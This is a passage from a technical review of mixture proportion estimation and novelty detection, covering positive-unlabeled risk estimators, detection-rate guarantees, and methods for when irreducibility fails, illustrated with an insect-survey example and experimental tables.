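When the two kinds of specimen overlap, meeting the objective's target for the share of the stream flagged is different from minimizing error. At π = 0.4, the target is 40%, but the four-cell detector with the lowest error flags only 12%.

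A wrong value π̂ shifts this target, but it changes the objective by at most 2wX|π̂ − π|. Zhang and colleagues prove that their classifier's objective exceeds the best achievable value by at most a sampling term plus a term proportional to the error in π̂. This guarantee applies to their objective, not to the misclassification rate. They tested wrong proportions only on a related problem with two unlabeled samples, where overstating the proportions by 10% to 30% raised recall, lowered precision and left accuracy fairly stable.

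In the PU experiments, the positive class made up a tenth of the unlabeled data. The new objective reached 91.0% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 87.0% for the non-negative risk. On CIFAR, the two were nearly equal, at 70.1% and 70.3%. Without the absolute value, accuracy was close to 50% on all five data sets.

A stream survey usually has clean specimens of several known species and has to tell these apart as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, extend the risk to this case. The network has one score for each known class and one for "unknown". For a clean specimen of class i, the loss Li penalizes a low score for that class and a high score for "unknown". For an unlabeled specimen, the loss Lu penalizes a low score for "unknown" and a high score for whichever known class ranks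 first. If πi is the share of class i in the stream, the risk is

Σ 2πi Ei[Li] + EX[Lu] − 2(1 − π).

With one known class, this is the 2014 formula applied to two scores. If there are several, the terms cancel exactly only when the network ranks each clean specimen's own class first among the known classes, so the risk is not strictly unbiased for a network that confuses those classes. As before, a correction keeps the estimate from going negative.

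The table shows accuracy in percent with four classes, one of them unknown and making up 20% of the data.

| Data set | Absolute-value correction | Replacing negatives with zero | No correction | Earlier unbiased risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.8 | 85.1 | 72.6 | 51.9 |
| KMNIST | 87.6 | 86.3 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | 95.0 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| House numbers | 79.1 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

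The gains are less consistent than claimed in the abstract. On MNIST with six or eight classes, classifiers trained with the earlier unbiased risk were about three percentage points more accurate than the new method at the same unknown share. The correction that replaces negative values with zero was unstable on the house numbers. With eight classes and an unknown share of 80%, its average accuracy was 31%, compared with 87% for the correction that takes the absolute value.

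Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the excess risk grows linearly with the largest error in any class's assumed share. They tested the effect of such errors on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, by changing the assumed shares while keeping their total fixed. Small errors had almost no effect on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and larger ones lowered it gradually. Errors chosen to do the most damage lowered it modestly over the range they tried, but each result is an average of only three runs.

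## 2018–2022: A guaranteed detection rate for unknown categories

A surveyor can use the 2010 detector to limit false alarms, or a PU classifier to minimize total error, but neither guarantees that she will detect a given share of the unknown species. When missing a novelty is dangerous, that share matters more than the number of false alarms. In 2018, Liu and colleagues published an algorithm that guarantees a detection rate chosen by the user, such as 95%, with as few false alarms as it can. The user must also supply the novelty proportion π, or an upper bound on it.

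### Recovering the scores of the novelties

The algorithm starts with an anomaly detector, a program that learns from clean data and gives higher scores to more unusual examples. It must then choose the threshold τ above which a score raises an alarm.

Let F0(x), Fm(x) and Fa(x) be the shares of nominal, mixture and novel specimens that score x or less. The mixture formula applies to scores as well, so Fm = (1 − π)F0 + πFa, and therefore

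Fa(x) = [Fm(x) − (1 − π)F0(x)] / π.

Denis used the same subtraction in 1998. If the learner knows π, she can estimate the right side from her two samples. Since Fa(τ) is the miss rate at threshold τ, she can detect a share 1 − q of the novelties by choosing the largest τ for which Fa(τ) is at most q. In practice, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Score every specimen in both samples.
2. At each observed score x, compute the shares F̂0(x) and F̂m(x) of the two samples that score x or less.
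3. Put these shares into the formula to get F̂a(x).
4. Return the largest observed score at which F̂a(x) is at most q.

Suppose the detector ranks cells 1 to 4 from most to least ordinary, and the surveyor wants to catch 90% of the novelties, so q = 0.1.

| Cells passed | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nominal data, F0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of mixture, Fm | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1 |
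| Share of novelties, Fa, if π = 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Share of novelties, Fa, if π = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

With π = 0.2 she can pass cells 1 and 2, so she flags cells 3 and 4 and has a false alarm rate of 50%. With π = 0.4 she can pass only cell 1, so she flags cells 2, 3 and 4 and her false alarm rate rises to 80%. If the true share is 0.4 but she uses 0.2, she catches 70% of the novelties instead of 90%, so underestimating π breaks the guarantee.

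The guarantee holds for any detector, but the number of false alarms depends on the detector's quality. The low-density rule treats cell 3 as the most ordinary, so it would pass that cell first. With π = 0.2, cell 3 contains 30% of the novelties, and passing it would miss the target detection rate, so the algorithm flags every specimen. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma with the two errors exchanged, ranking specimens by hX/h0 gives the fewest false alarms for any detection rate.

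### How many specimens the guarantee takes

Theorem 1 covers two samples of equal size n. If

n > ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm detects at least a share 1 − q − ε of future novelties.

The proof uses an inequality that Pascal Massart published in 1990. For n draws from a distribution F, the largest gap between the empirical distribution F̂ and F exceeds t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). The bound holds for every threshold at once, which is necessary because the algorithm picks its threshold after seeing the data.

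Subtracting the true formula for Fa from the estimated one gives

F̂a − Fa = (1/π)(F̂m − Fm) − ((1 − π)/π)(F̂0 − F0).

If both gaps on the right are at most t, the error in F̂a is at most t(2 − π)/π. Choosing t = πε/(2 − π) keeps this error within ε. For the stated n, Massart's inequality shows that each sample exceeds the limit t with probability at most 1 − √(1 − δ). The samples are independent, so both stay within it with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case,

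Fa(τ) ≤ F̂a(τ) + ε ≤ q + ε,

which completes the proof. For ε = δ = 0.05, the required sizes are as follows.

| Novelty proportion π | Specimens needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 |
| 0.2 | 71,000 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 million |
| 0.01 | 35 million |

With q = 0.05, these samples guarantee a detection rate of only 90%. To guarantee 95%, the surveyor has to split the permitted 5% of misses between q and ε. An equal split takes four times as many specimens, about 1.3 million in each sample at π = 0.1. She could reduce that number by making q smaller and ε larger, but a smaller q lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

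Labels would greatly reduce the number of specimens needed. By Massart's inequality, 738 labeled novelties are enough to estimate Fa to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At π = 0.1, a taxonomist would find that many by identifying about 7,400 stream specimens, whereas Theorem 1 requires 315,000 unlabeled specimens and as many clean ones. Theorem 1 requires more because the subtraction divides the sampling error in both distributions by π.

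The guarantee still holds when π changes between training and use, so Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the unlabeled sample with novelties where possible. If the surveyor can find a stream with the same unknown species at π = 0.2 instead of 0.05, she needs about one nineteenth as many specimens.

### When the surveyor has only an upper bound

A biologist may be confident that at most 20% of a stream's insects belong to unknown species without knowing the exact share. If she uses an upper bound π′ in place of π, the formula gives

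Fa′ = (1 − π/π′)F0 + (π/π′)Fa,

which is the score distribution of a blend of ordinary insects and real novelties. The guarantee carries over if the anomaly detector is admissible, meaning that F0(x) ≥ Fm(x) at every score x. Such a detector always flags at least as large a share of the mixture as of the nominal data.

For an admissible detector, F0 is at least as large as Fa, so the blend Fa′ is too. Any threshold that keeps Fa′ at or below q therefore keeps the true miss rate at or below q. The corollary gives the same guarantee as Theorem 1, with π′ replacing π in the sample size. A looser bound needs fewer specimens because the blend is easier to estimate than the novelties alone.

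The guarantee can fail if the detector is not admissible. Suppose that 20% of the novelties but only 2% of ordinary insects score below some threshold, because one unknown species looks more typical than most ordinary insects. With π = 0.2 and π′ = 0.5, the estimated miss rate at that threshold is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 9.2%. A surveyor with q = 0.1 would accept the threshold and miss 20% of the novelties. She can look for this problem in her data because admissibility concerns only F0 and Fm, but she cannot check irreducibility in the same way.

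A loose bound also causes false alarms, even with a perfect detector. The ordinary part of the blend alone must satisfy (1 − π/π′)F0(τ) ≤ q, so with unlimited data the false alarm rate is at least

1 − qπ′/(π′ − π)

whenever this number is positive. The next table applies the formula to a true share of 10% and q = 0.05.

| Assumed share π′ | 10.5% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
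| Lowest possible false alarm rate | 0% | 45% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 94% |

An overstated share of novelties counts some ordinary insects as novel, and the algorithm has to catch 95% of the combined group. A surveyor who overstates the share by one percentage point therefore has to flag nearly half of the ordinary insects, even if every novelty scores higher than every ordinary insect. To avoid such false alarms, the estimated share π′ must not exceed π/(1 − q), where π is the true share and q is the permitted miss rate. The relative error in the estimate can therefore be only about as large as q.

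### The experiments of 2018

Liu and colleagues used the Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that a few splits separate from the rest. They built 1,000 trees, each from a random fifth of the clean data, and scored each clean point using only the trees built without it. Using all the trees would have made the clean points look more ordinary than new nominal data and distorted F̂0.

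In the simulated data, ordinary points had nine independent measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each novelty had three or four randomly chosen measurements with mean 3 instead. The target detection rate was 95%, and each setting was repeated 100 times. The table shows the average detection rate for three sample sizes, followed by the average false alarm rate for the largest.

| π | Detected, n = 100 | Detected, n = 1,000 | Detected, n = 10,000 | False alarms, n = 10,000 |
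|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.6% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.10 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.20 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 1.4% |

The true 95% threshold would have had a false alarm rate of about 1.4%. When novelties were rare and the samples small, the algorithm tended to set the threshold too high and miss the 95% target. With 100 specimens and π = 0.01, the unlabeled sample contains only about one novelty.

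The algorithm did much better than the theorem guarantees. With 10,000 points in each sample and π = 0.1, Theorem 1 guarantees a detection rate of only 67%, but the rate was at least 92% in 95 of the 100 runs. Across the settings with a 95% target, the theorem would have required between 38 and nearly 3,000 times the actual sample size to guarantee the observed results. One reason is that Massart's inequality allows for the noisiest threshold, where half of the scores lie on each side. A good detector sets its threshold near the top of the nominal scores, where F̂0 is less noisy.

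Sampling noise can also make F̂a negative, or make it fall as the score rises, which no true distribution function can do. Liu and colleagues tried replacing it with the closest non-decreasing function, limited to values between 0 and 1. This raised the detection rate but caused far more false alarms. At π = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the false alarm rate rose from 1.7% to 31.3%. The replacement can lower the threshold but never raise it, because both functions are above q at every score beyond the original threshold.

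Liu and colleagues next ran experiments on data sets from the public UCI repository, treating some classes in each as known and the others as unknown. With the correct π and a target detection rate of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the data set and on π. Detection rates were close to 95% on three data sets and lower on some of the smaller ones.

False alarm rates were higher for images, at 33% to 40% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 62% to 67% on Tiny ImageNet, where 200 classes of photographs were known and 800 unknown. At π = 0.1, the Tiny ImageNet detector caught 90% of the unknown images, but only about one in seven flagged images was unknown, so a scientist who had to check every alarm would gain little from it.

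Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of overstating π by 0.002 to 0.01 on the UCI data. The detection rate rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, while the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 33.6 points. They obtained similar results with LODA, a detector that scores points using random projections. On the Shuttle data, overstating π as 0.408 when it was 0.4 raised LODA's false alarm rate from 6% to 22% and its detection rate from 94.9% to 99.7%.

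The same overstatement of 0.008 at π = 0.1 raised LODA's false alarm rate on Shuttle from 9.5% to 20%. With unlimited data, the rate would have been at least 32%. The observed increase was probably smaller because of noise, since the algorithm takes the highest threshold at which F̂a happens to be at or below q.

### Can the data supply the upper bound?

In 2018, Liu and colleagues wrote that they believed a method could estimate a tight upper bound on π from the data, but they had not found one guaranteed to do so. Their paper does not cite a 2010 theorem by Blanchard and colleagues, which rules out any distribution-free, non-trivial upper confidence bound on π, even when the novelty distribution is irreducible.

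With continuous data, the proof of that theorem also limits what any method can guarantee about detection rates. It uses an all-novel stream whose samples are almost indistinguishable from the surveyor's. A method that guarantees 95% detection for all irreducible novelties must flag about 95% of that stream, and therefore about 95% of the surveyor's stream too, whatever its real share of novelties. If that share is 10%, at least 94% of the ordinary insects raise false alarms. The trivial bound π′ = 1 gives the same result, and no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions.

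Several assumptions would make the 2018 hope achievable. If only finitely many observations are possible and the novelties are irreducible, the surveyor can again use the smallest cell ratio. In the four-cell example with 10,000 specimens in each sample, this gave an upper bound of 36%. With π′ = 0.36 and q = 0.1, the algorithm flags cells 2, 3 and 4 and has a false alarm rate of 80%, compared with 50% if she knew that π was 0.2.

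With continuous data, she could instead name an anchor set, which is a region that contains no novelties. She might know of one if biologists have already described every species with a certain body form. The lower confidence limit for the ratio of mixture to nominal data in that region gives an upper limit for π. If she knew that cell 1 was an anchor set, 10,000 specimens in each sample would give a 95% upper limit of just under 27%.

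She does not need to know which region it is, only that one exists in a family of regions with limited VC dimension and has at least a certain nominal probability. She can then take the smallest ratio among all regions in the family that meet this minimum, allowing for sampling error. The region without novelties is one of the candidates, so the smallest ratio cannot be above 1 − π. The minimum probability rules out novelties that differ from the mixture only in a form too rare to appear in the samples.

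Liu and colleagues suggest bounding π by inspecting a sample of the test data, which needs no assumption about the novelty distribution. If a taxonomist identifies 300 random stream specimens and finds that 60 belong to unknown species, the 95% upper limit for π is about 24%. Getting this limit takes far less work than labeling enough novelties to estimate Fa directly, but it may still be loose enough to cause many false alarms.

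### The 2022 extension

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, gave up on a general upper bound, citing the 2010 theorem. They noted that the corollary is still useful when an expert can supply a valid bound. They also added a guarantee about false alarms, a rule for dividing the sampling effort, and tests of several estimators of π.

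The false alarm guarantee applies after the algorithm has chosen its threshold. With slightly larger samples than in Theorem 1, the detection guarantee holds and the false alarm rate is at most

1 − F̂0(τ) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

both with overall probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05 and π = 0.1, this takes about 366,000 specimens in each sample instead of 315,000, and the square root is then only a quarter of a percentage point. The surveyor learns how many false alarms to expect, but she cannot set a limit of her own as well. If the scores of novel and ordinary specimens overlap, no threshold may satisfy both requirements.

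The new paper also considers a fixed total number of specimens. If the surveyor allows the same probability of error for each sample, the best ratio of unlabeled to clean specimens is (1 − π)^(−2/3), so the unlabeled sample should contain 52% of the total at π = 0.1, 61% at π = 0.5 and 82% at π = 0.9. At π = 0.5, she needs about 4% fewer specimens to reach the same ε than with an equal division. The choice of ratio makes almost no difference when novelties are rare. The calculation treats both kinds of specimen as equally easy to obtain, although a taxonomist has to identify the clean ones.

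In new experiments on the UCI data, false alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, a much wider range than in 2018, though some of the data sets and sample sizes were different. The Isolation Forest did very badly on Covertype, even with the true π. Overstating π by up to 0.01 raised false alarm rates by as much as 0.246, while detection rates rose by 0.001 to 0.047. The figures depend on the experiment, but both papers found that small errors in π could cause many false alarms.

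For users without an upper bound, Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators of the minimal proportion π*, including the kernel and ROC methods. Their own estimator builds on a 2016 method of Patra and Sen. For each candidate share, it measures how far the remainder is from a valid distribution, as the kernel method does, but it works with scores. It then simulates mixtures with that share to find how large this distance would be by chance. The estimate is the smallest share for which the observed distance falls within the middle half of the simulated distances.

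In simulations with at most 1,000 points in each sample, the ROC methods tended to underestimate the share. The kernel methods and the new estimator tended to overestimate it, and the kernel methods' errors were severe when both the share and the samples were small. On six UCI data sets, four of the five estimators performed similarly. The fifth, a technique from the 2002 text classification work, overestimated π and caused many false alarms. The new estimator was among the best, except on Covertype with Isolation Forest scores, where it seriously underestimated the share.

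The paper recommends computing the new estimate and two others based on a classifier, then using the new one if all three are similar and the estimate from the classifier's ROC curve if they are not. With enough data, the threshold algorithm gave detection rates near the target when it used an estimated π. But the detection rate is not guaranteed, because even an unbiased estimate of π is often below the true value. An estimate based on the ROC curve is especially risky because it tends to be too low.

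The problem is worse when irreducibility fails, because all nine methods are designed to estimate π*, which is then below π. More data would only make the surveyor more confident in a threshold that misses too many novelties.

### Novelties without a fixed distribution

Liu and colleagues think it is appropriate to assume a fixed novelty distribution for an insect survey, but not for adversarial settings, where someone can choose inputs that the detector is likely to miss. They write that a PAC guarantee makes no sense in those settings and that some other form of safety guarantee is needed.

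The assumption can also fail in a survey without an adversary. A detection rate of 95% is an average over all novelties, so the detector might miss every specimen of one species that makes up 5% of the novelties and catch all the others. If that species spreads until it accounts for half of the novelties, the detection rate falls to 50%. The guarantee does not cover such changes in the mix of unknown species. The surveyor would have to collect a new unlabeled sample and choose the threshold again.

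## 2018–2026: What can be done when irreducibility fails

The estimators in the earlier sections converge at best to π*, the smallest share of novelties that explains the mixture. If P1 contains a portion β of the nominal distribution, then π* = (1 − β)π, so these estimators understate the true share by a fraction β however many specimens the surveyor collects. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem since 2018, but those that recover π need either information beyond the two samples or a different assumption about the novelties.

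### Where the condition fails

Irreducibility fails when the features never make it nearly certain that an item is ordinary. In a marketing example from Zhu and colleagues, a company has records of past buyers and wants to know what share of a new population will buy. Buyers take the place of the ordinary insects. A few demographic features cannot make a purchase certain. If 6% of the population will buy, but even the likeliest customers have only a 60% chance of buying, a standard estimator of that share converges to 0.06/0.6, or 10%.

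In another of their examples, from public health, the clean sample consists of people who have reported a condition such as smoking, and the aim is to estimate how many people in a target group would report it. If at most 70% of smokers of any age or background admit to smoking, the people who don't report it include smokers with the same recorded features as those who do.

Learning from noisy labels, or from two unlabeled samples that mix the same classes in different proportions, requires mutual irreducibility, which fails if either class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's.

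Irreducibility always fails when an annotator marks only pairs of specimens that belong to the same class, without naming the class. If 80% of the stream is ordinary, such pairs make up 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of all pairs. The standard approach treats the stream as a mixture of specimens from same-class pairs and specimens from mixed pairs. Each mixed pair has one ordinary and one novel specimen, so the distribution of specimens from mixed pairs always contains some of the distribution from same-class pairs. A standard estimator would put the share of same-class pairs at 85% instead of 68%, even if novel and ordinary insects never looked alike.

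### Overlap everywhere does not rule out irreducibility

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the pair example in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*. In an appendix, they also make the broader claim that irreducibility fails in positive and unlabeled learning if every instance could belong to either class. This is false in general, but true when only finitely many observations are possible, because the smallest of finitely many positive likelihood ratios is positive.

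Novelties can be irreducible even when any measurement could come from either distribution, as with N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). Zhu and colleagues use this pair as their test case for data that satisfy irreducibility. The same is true of counts if, for example, the number of spines on an insect follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2 for ordinary species and mean 1 for novel ones. Every count is possible in both groups, but the likelihood ratio of novel to ordinary at k spines is e/2^k, which falls toward zero as k grows. If the means are swapped, the ratio is never below 1/e, so about 37% of the novelty distribution is a copy of P0, the ordinary distribution.

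The correct condition is that the probability of being novel stays above some fixed ε > 0 for every observation that ordinary data can produce. This is equivalent to

h1(x)/h0(x) ≥ ε(1 − π) / [(1 − ε)π],

which keeps the ratio away from zero. Yao and colleagues state the condition correctly in a footnote to their introduction.

### Moving part of the data to the nominal side

Their method, regrouping, changes the problem into one that satisfies the condition. Choose a region A and count all novelties in it as ordinary. The remaining novelties never fall in A, so A is now an anchor set, and a standard estimator converges to

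π(1 − P1(A)).

After regrouping, the estimate is too low by πP1(A) instead of πβ. If A is a region where P1(A)/P0(A) has its smallest value, β, then P1(A) = βP0(A), so regrouping multiplies the error by P0(A). In the four-cell example, where the true share is 40% and P1 = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), regrouping cell 1 reclassifies a tenth of the novelties and raises the estimate from 20% to 36%.

To carry this out, the surveyor would have to add the right number of cell 1 novelties to the clean sample, but she has no labeled novelties. If she knew that number, she could find π without regrouping. Cell 1 contains 16% of the stream, and novelties in that cell make up 4% of the stream, so the ordinary insects there make up 12%. Dividing by P0 = 0.2 gives 1 − π = 0.6.

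The practical algorithm replaces the missing novelties with unlabeled specimens:

1. Train a classifier to separate the clean sample from the stream sample.
2. Copy the 10% of stream specimens that look most ordinary into the clean sample.
3. Run a standard estimator on the enlarged clean sample and the stream sample.

The copied specimens include ordinary insects as well as novelties. With equal, very large samples from the four cells, cell 1 grows from 20% of the clean sample to 0.30/1.10, or 27%. The lowest ratio of mixture to nominal probability falls from 0.80 to 0.59, so the estimate of π becomes 41%. This is almost right if the true share is 40%, but the algorithm gives the same estimate if the true share is 20%. Copying 5% instead of 10% changes the estimate to 33%.

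Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealized form of this algorithm always lowers the estimated nominal weight, so it introduces a bias when irreducibility holds. They tested it on the N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) pair with 500 clean points and 1,500 unlabeled ones, of which 25% were novel. Regrouping copied 10% of the unlabeled sample, or 150 points, into the clean sample. Average estimates of the novel share from four standard methods ranged from 16% to 32% before regrouping and from 45% to 53% after it.

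Yao and colleagues had reported better results on nine real data sets. The table shows the average absolute error over those data sets and three sample sizes. KM1 and KM2 are the kernel estimators of Ramaswamy and colleagues.

| Estimator | Original | With regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMax | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.311 | 0.297 |
| KM1 | 0.146 | 0.121 |
| KM2 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| ROC | 0.157 | 0.136 |

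Regrouping lowered all five average errors, though it increased the errors of KM1, KM2 and ROC on the Shuttle data at every sample size. The improvement does not show that irreducibility failed in these data sets, because small samples or a poor classifier can also make the estimate of the nominal weight too high, and a method that lowers the estimate will help in those cases too.

### One region where the answer is known

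Zhu and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For any observation x that ordinary data can produce,

1 − π = Pr(ordinary | x) · hX(x)/h0(x).

The two samples determine the ratio on the right, so the probability for one kind of specimen is enough to determine π. If a taxonomist finds that 75% of the stream's cell 1 specimens are ordinary, then 1 − π = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Cell 3 would work equally well, even though 35% of its specimens are novel in this case.

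Their theorem extends this to any region A where ordinary data occur. If s is the highest probability that a point in A is ordinary, then 1 − π equals s times the lowest value of hX/h0 in A. Irreducibility is the special case in which A includes every place where ordinary data occur and s = 1.

Standard estimators look for the lowest ratio over all the data, and cannot restrict the search to A. Zhu and colleagues therefore thin out the stream sample so that the lowest ratio gives the right answer. The surveyor supplies a function u(x) that is never below the true probability that x is ordinary and, inside A, never above s. The procedure then has three steps:

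1. Keep each stream specimen x with probability u(x), and record the share c of specimens kept.
2. Run any standard estimator on the clean sample and the kept specimens to get a nominal weight.
3. Multiply this weight by c to estimate 1 − π.

The table applies this to 2,000 stream specimens with a true share of 0.4. It assumes that the surveyor knows the probability only for cell 1 and sets u = 1 elsewhere.

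| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimens in the sample | 320 | 520 | 920 | 240 |
| Probability of keeping each, u | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specimens kept | 240 | 520 | 920 | 240 |
| Share of kept specimens divided by P0 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.96 | infinite |

She keeps 1,920 specimens, so c = 0.96. The lowest ratio is 0.625, and 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.6. The 80 discarded specimens were chosen at random from cell 1, but their number equals the number of novelties there.

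The method works in general because of how the density of the kept specimens, u·hX/c, compares with h0. Multiplying this density by c and dividing by h0 gives u·hX/h0. This ratio is at least 1 − π everywhere because u is never too low, and it comes arbitrarily close to 1 − π in A.

If u is valid but too high in A, the estimate still lies between π* and π. For example, u = 0.9 in cell 1 gives an estimate of 28%. But if u is too low, the estimate can exceed the true share. With u = 0.6, it would be 52%.

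Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if some region attains the lowest ratio after thinning, the error can shrink at the same rate as under the anchor set assumption. The proof assumes that u meets the theorem's conditions exactly, so the result does not cover errors from estimating u.

### Where the extra information comes from

An expert who can identify only some kinds of insect can supply u for those kinds. If the expert could identify every kind, the surveyor could simply ask the expert to identify a random sample of the stream, then count the novelties.

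In gamma spectroscopy, the source emits nothing at the energies on either side of its main peak, so every count there is background. Physicists can interpolate between the two sides to estimate the background under the peak, then calculate an upper bound on the source's share at each energy. In marketing, a survey of buying intentions can provide the bound if people are more likely to express interest than to buy, and if the bound is exact for at least some customers who might buy. For underreported conditions, hospital records can identify patients who certainly have the condition, and the rate at which these patients report it gives u for that group.

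The table shows average absolute errors in two sets of experiments. The gamma-ray data were simulated, with cesium-137 as the source and 50,000 counts in each sample. The benchmark columns show averages over four standard data sets. DEDPUL compares estimated densities of the two samples, and TIcE searches for nearly pure regions with a decision tree.

| Estimator | Gamma rays, original | Regrouped | Subsampled | Benchmarks, original | Regrouped | Subsampled |
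|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.146 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Kernel | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.031 |
| TIcE | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.039 |

Subsampling had the lowest error in all eight comparisons. On a separate set of simulated Gaussian data, however, it raised the error of Elkan and Noto's method from 0.045 to 0.067.

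The gamma-ray results are more convincing than the benchmark results because the extra information came from the spectrum itself. Zhu and colleagues thought irreducibility held in many classification benchmarks, so they created violations by moving 10% or 20% of the positive examples to the negative class. They then gave the subsampling method a labeled sample almost as large as the unlabeled one. The share of positives in that labeled sample was within 1.3 percentage points of the true share, so counting its labels would have given a smaller average error than any method in the table. A real company would not know that its survey matched its market so closely. The benchmarks therefore show that subsampling removes the bias when good labels are available, but they don't show how often a learner will have such labels without already knowing the true share.

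### Linearly independent components

*An Efficient and Provable Approach for Mixture Proportion Estimation Using Linear Independence Assumption* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that no component distribution is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. Yao and colleagues cite it for the setting where the learner has labeled samples of both classes as well as unlabeled samples of the mixture.

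Two distributions are linearly independent whenever they differ, so in that setting the assumption asks no more than Sanderson and Scott's method does. For any region A to which P0 and P1 give different probabilities,

π = [PX(A) − P0(A)] / [P1(A) − P0(A)].

With P1 = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), cell 4 gives 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, which is the true share even though P1 contains a large portion of P0. The learner can check the assumption by comparing the labeled samples. For a fixed region, the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n.

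Assuming linear independence does not let a surveyor determine π without labeled novelties. For example, the novelty distributions (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) are both linearly independent of P0 and fit the same stream, with novelty shares of 20% and 40% respectively.

### Features that are independent among novelties

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) uses the relationship between features instead. With a clean nominal sample, the method requires two features that are independent of each other among the novelties, though they may be related among ordinary insects.

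For each candidate share p, the learner computes the same remainder as in the kernel method, [PX − (1 − p)P0]/p. At p = π, the remainder is P1, in which the features are independent. At any other p, the remainder combines P1 with a positive or negative amount of P0, which usually makes the features dependent.

Suppose the surveyor records whether each insect is large and whether it has gills.

| | Neither | Gills only | Large only | Both |
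|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution P0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Novelty distribution P1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixture PX, with π = 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Every cell contains both kinds of insect, and P1 contains a portion 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 of P0, so a standard estimator returns 15%. The correct share can be found from the covariance between the two yes/no features in the remainder, which is zero when the features are independent.

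| Candidate share p | 15% | 25% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance in the remainder | −0.111 | −0.034 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

The equation for zero covariance is quadratic and can have a second solution. If the ordinary insects had proportions 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the true share were 20%, then shares of 20% and 45% would both leave remainders with independent features. Hirose and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate with a different function of the features and keeping the solution that fits both. This can work for continuous measurements, but for two yes/no features every function leads to the same equation, so the surveyor would need another feature.

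If the search interval contains only one solution, Hirose and colleagues prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal and that its error shrinks as 1/√n when both samples grow in proportion. They also extend the method to features that are independent only after accounting for a third, as length and weight might be among novelties of the same age.

The learner can partly test the assumption that the features are independent in the remainder. It estimates π from one average, forms the remainder, and uses a kernel test to look for any other dependence. In simulations with 1,000 points in each of two mixtures, the test rejected independence about 4% of the time when it was true, close to the intended 5%. It detected a correlation of 0.2 in 92% of the samples. With two yes/no features, the test can't check the assumption, because setting their covariance to zero already makes them independent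 in the remainder.

Passing the test does not prove that the novelties have independent features. The mixture in the table could instead contain 70% novelties whose features are dependent. The remainder at 40% would still have independent features, so the surveyor would accept the wrong share. To prove that the test detects dependence in large samples, Hirose and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur.

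Their method had lower errors than DEDPUL, KM2, and Elkan and Noto's method on simulated data and three public data sets. On Wine, for example, its average error was 0.031, compared with 0.077 for the best alternative. But they had made two groups of features independent within each class by resampling them separately. In unaltered data on breast tumors, they found 88 suitable feature pairs when benign tumors were the unseen class, and the average error was 0.028. In data on dry beans, they found only two pairs for one unseen class and four for another. They used labels to find all these pairs, which someone without labeled novelties could not do. Testing many pairs on unlabeled data would also let some unsuitable ones pass by chance.

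### Several mixtures and no clean sample

In *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) apply the same principle to learners who have only mixtures. They assume that each component has at least one pair of features that are independent within it, though the pair may differ between components. For example, a surveyor with no reference collection could sample two streams that contain the same two populations in different proportions.

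The learner looks for weights, some of them negative, that combine the mixtures into a distribution in which a chosen pair of features is independent. Under three conditions, every such combination is one of the original components:

- The mixtures have to differ enough in their proportions for the components to be recoverable if those proportions were known.
- If two components are both independent on the same pair, each of the two features must have a different distribution in one component than in the other. A more general rank condition covers three or more components.
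- No combination that includes a component with dependent features may happen to look independent.

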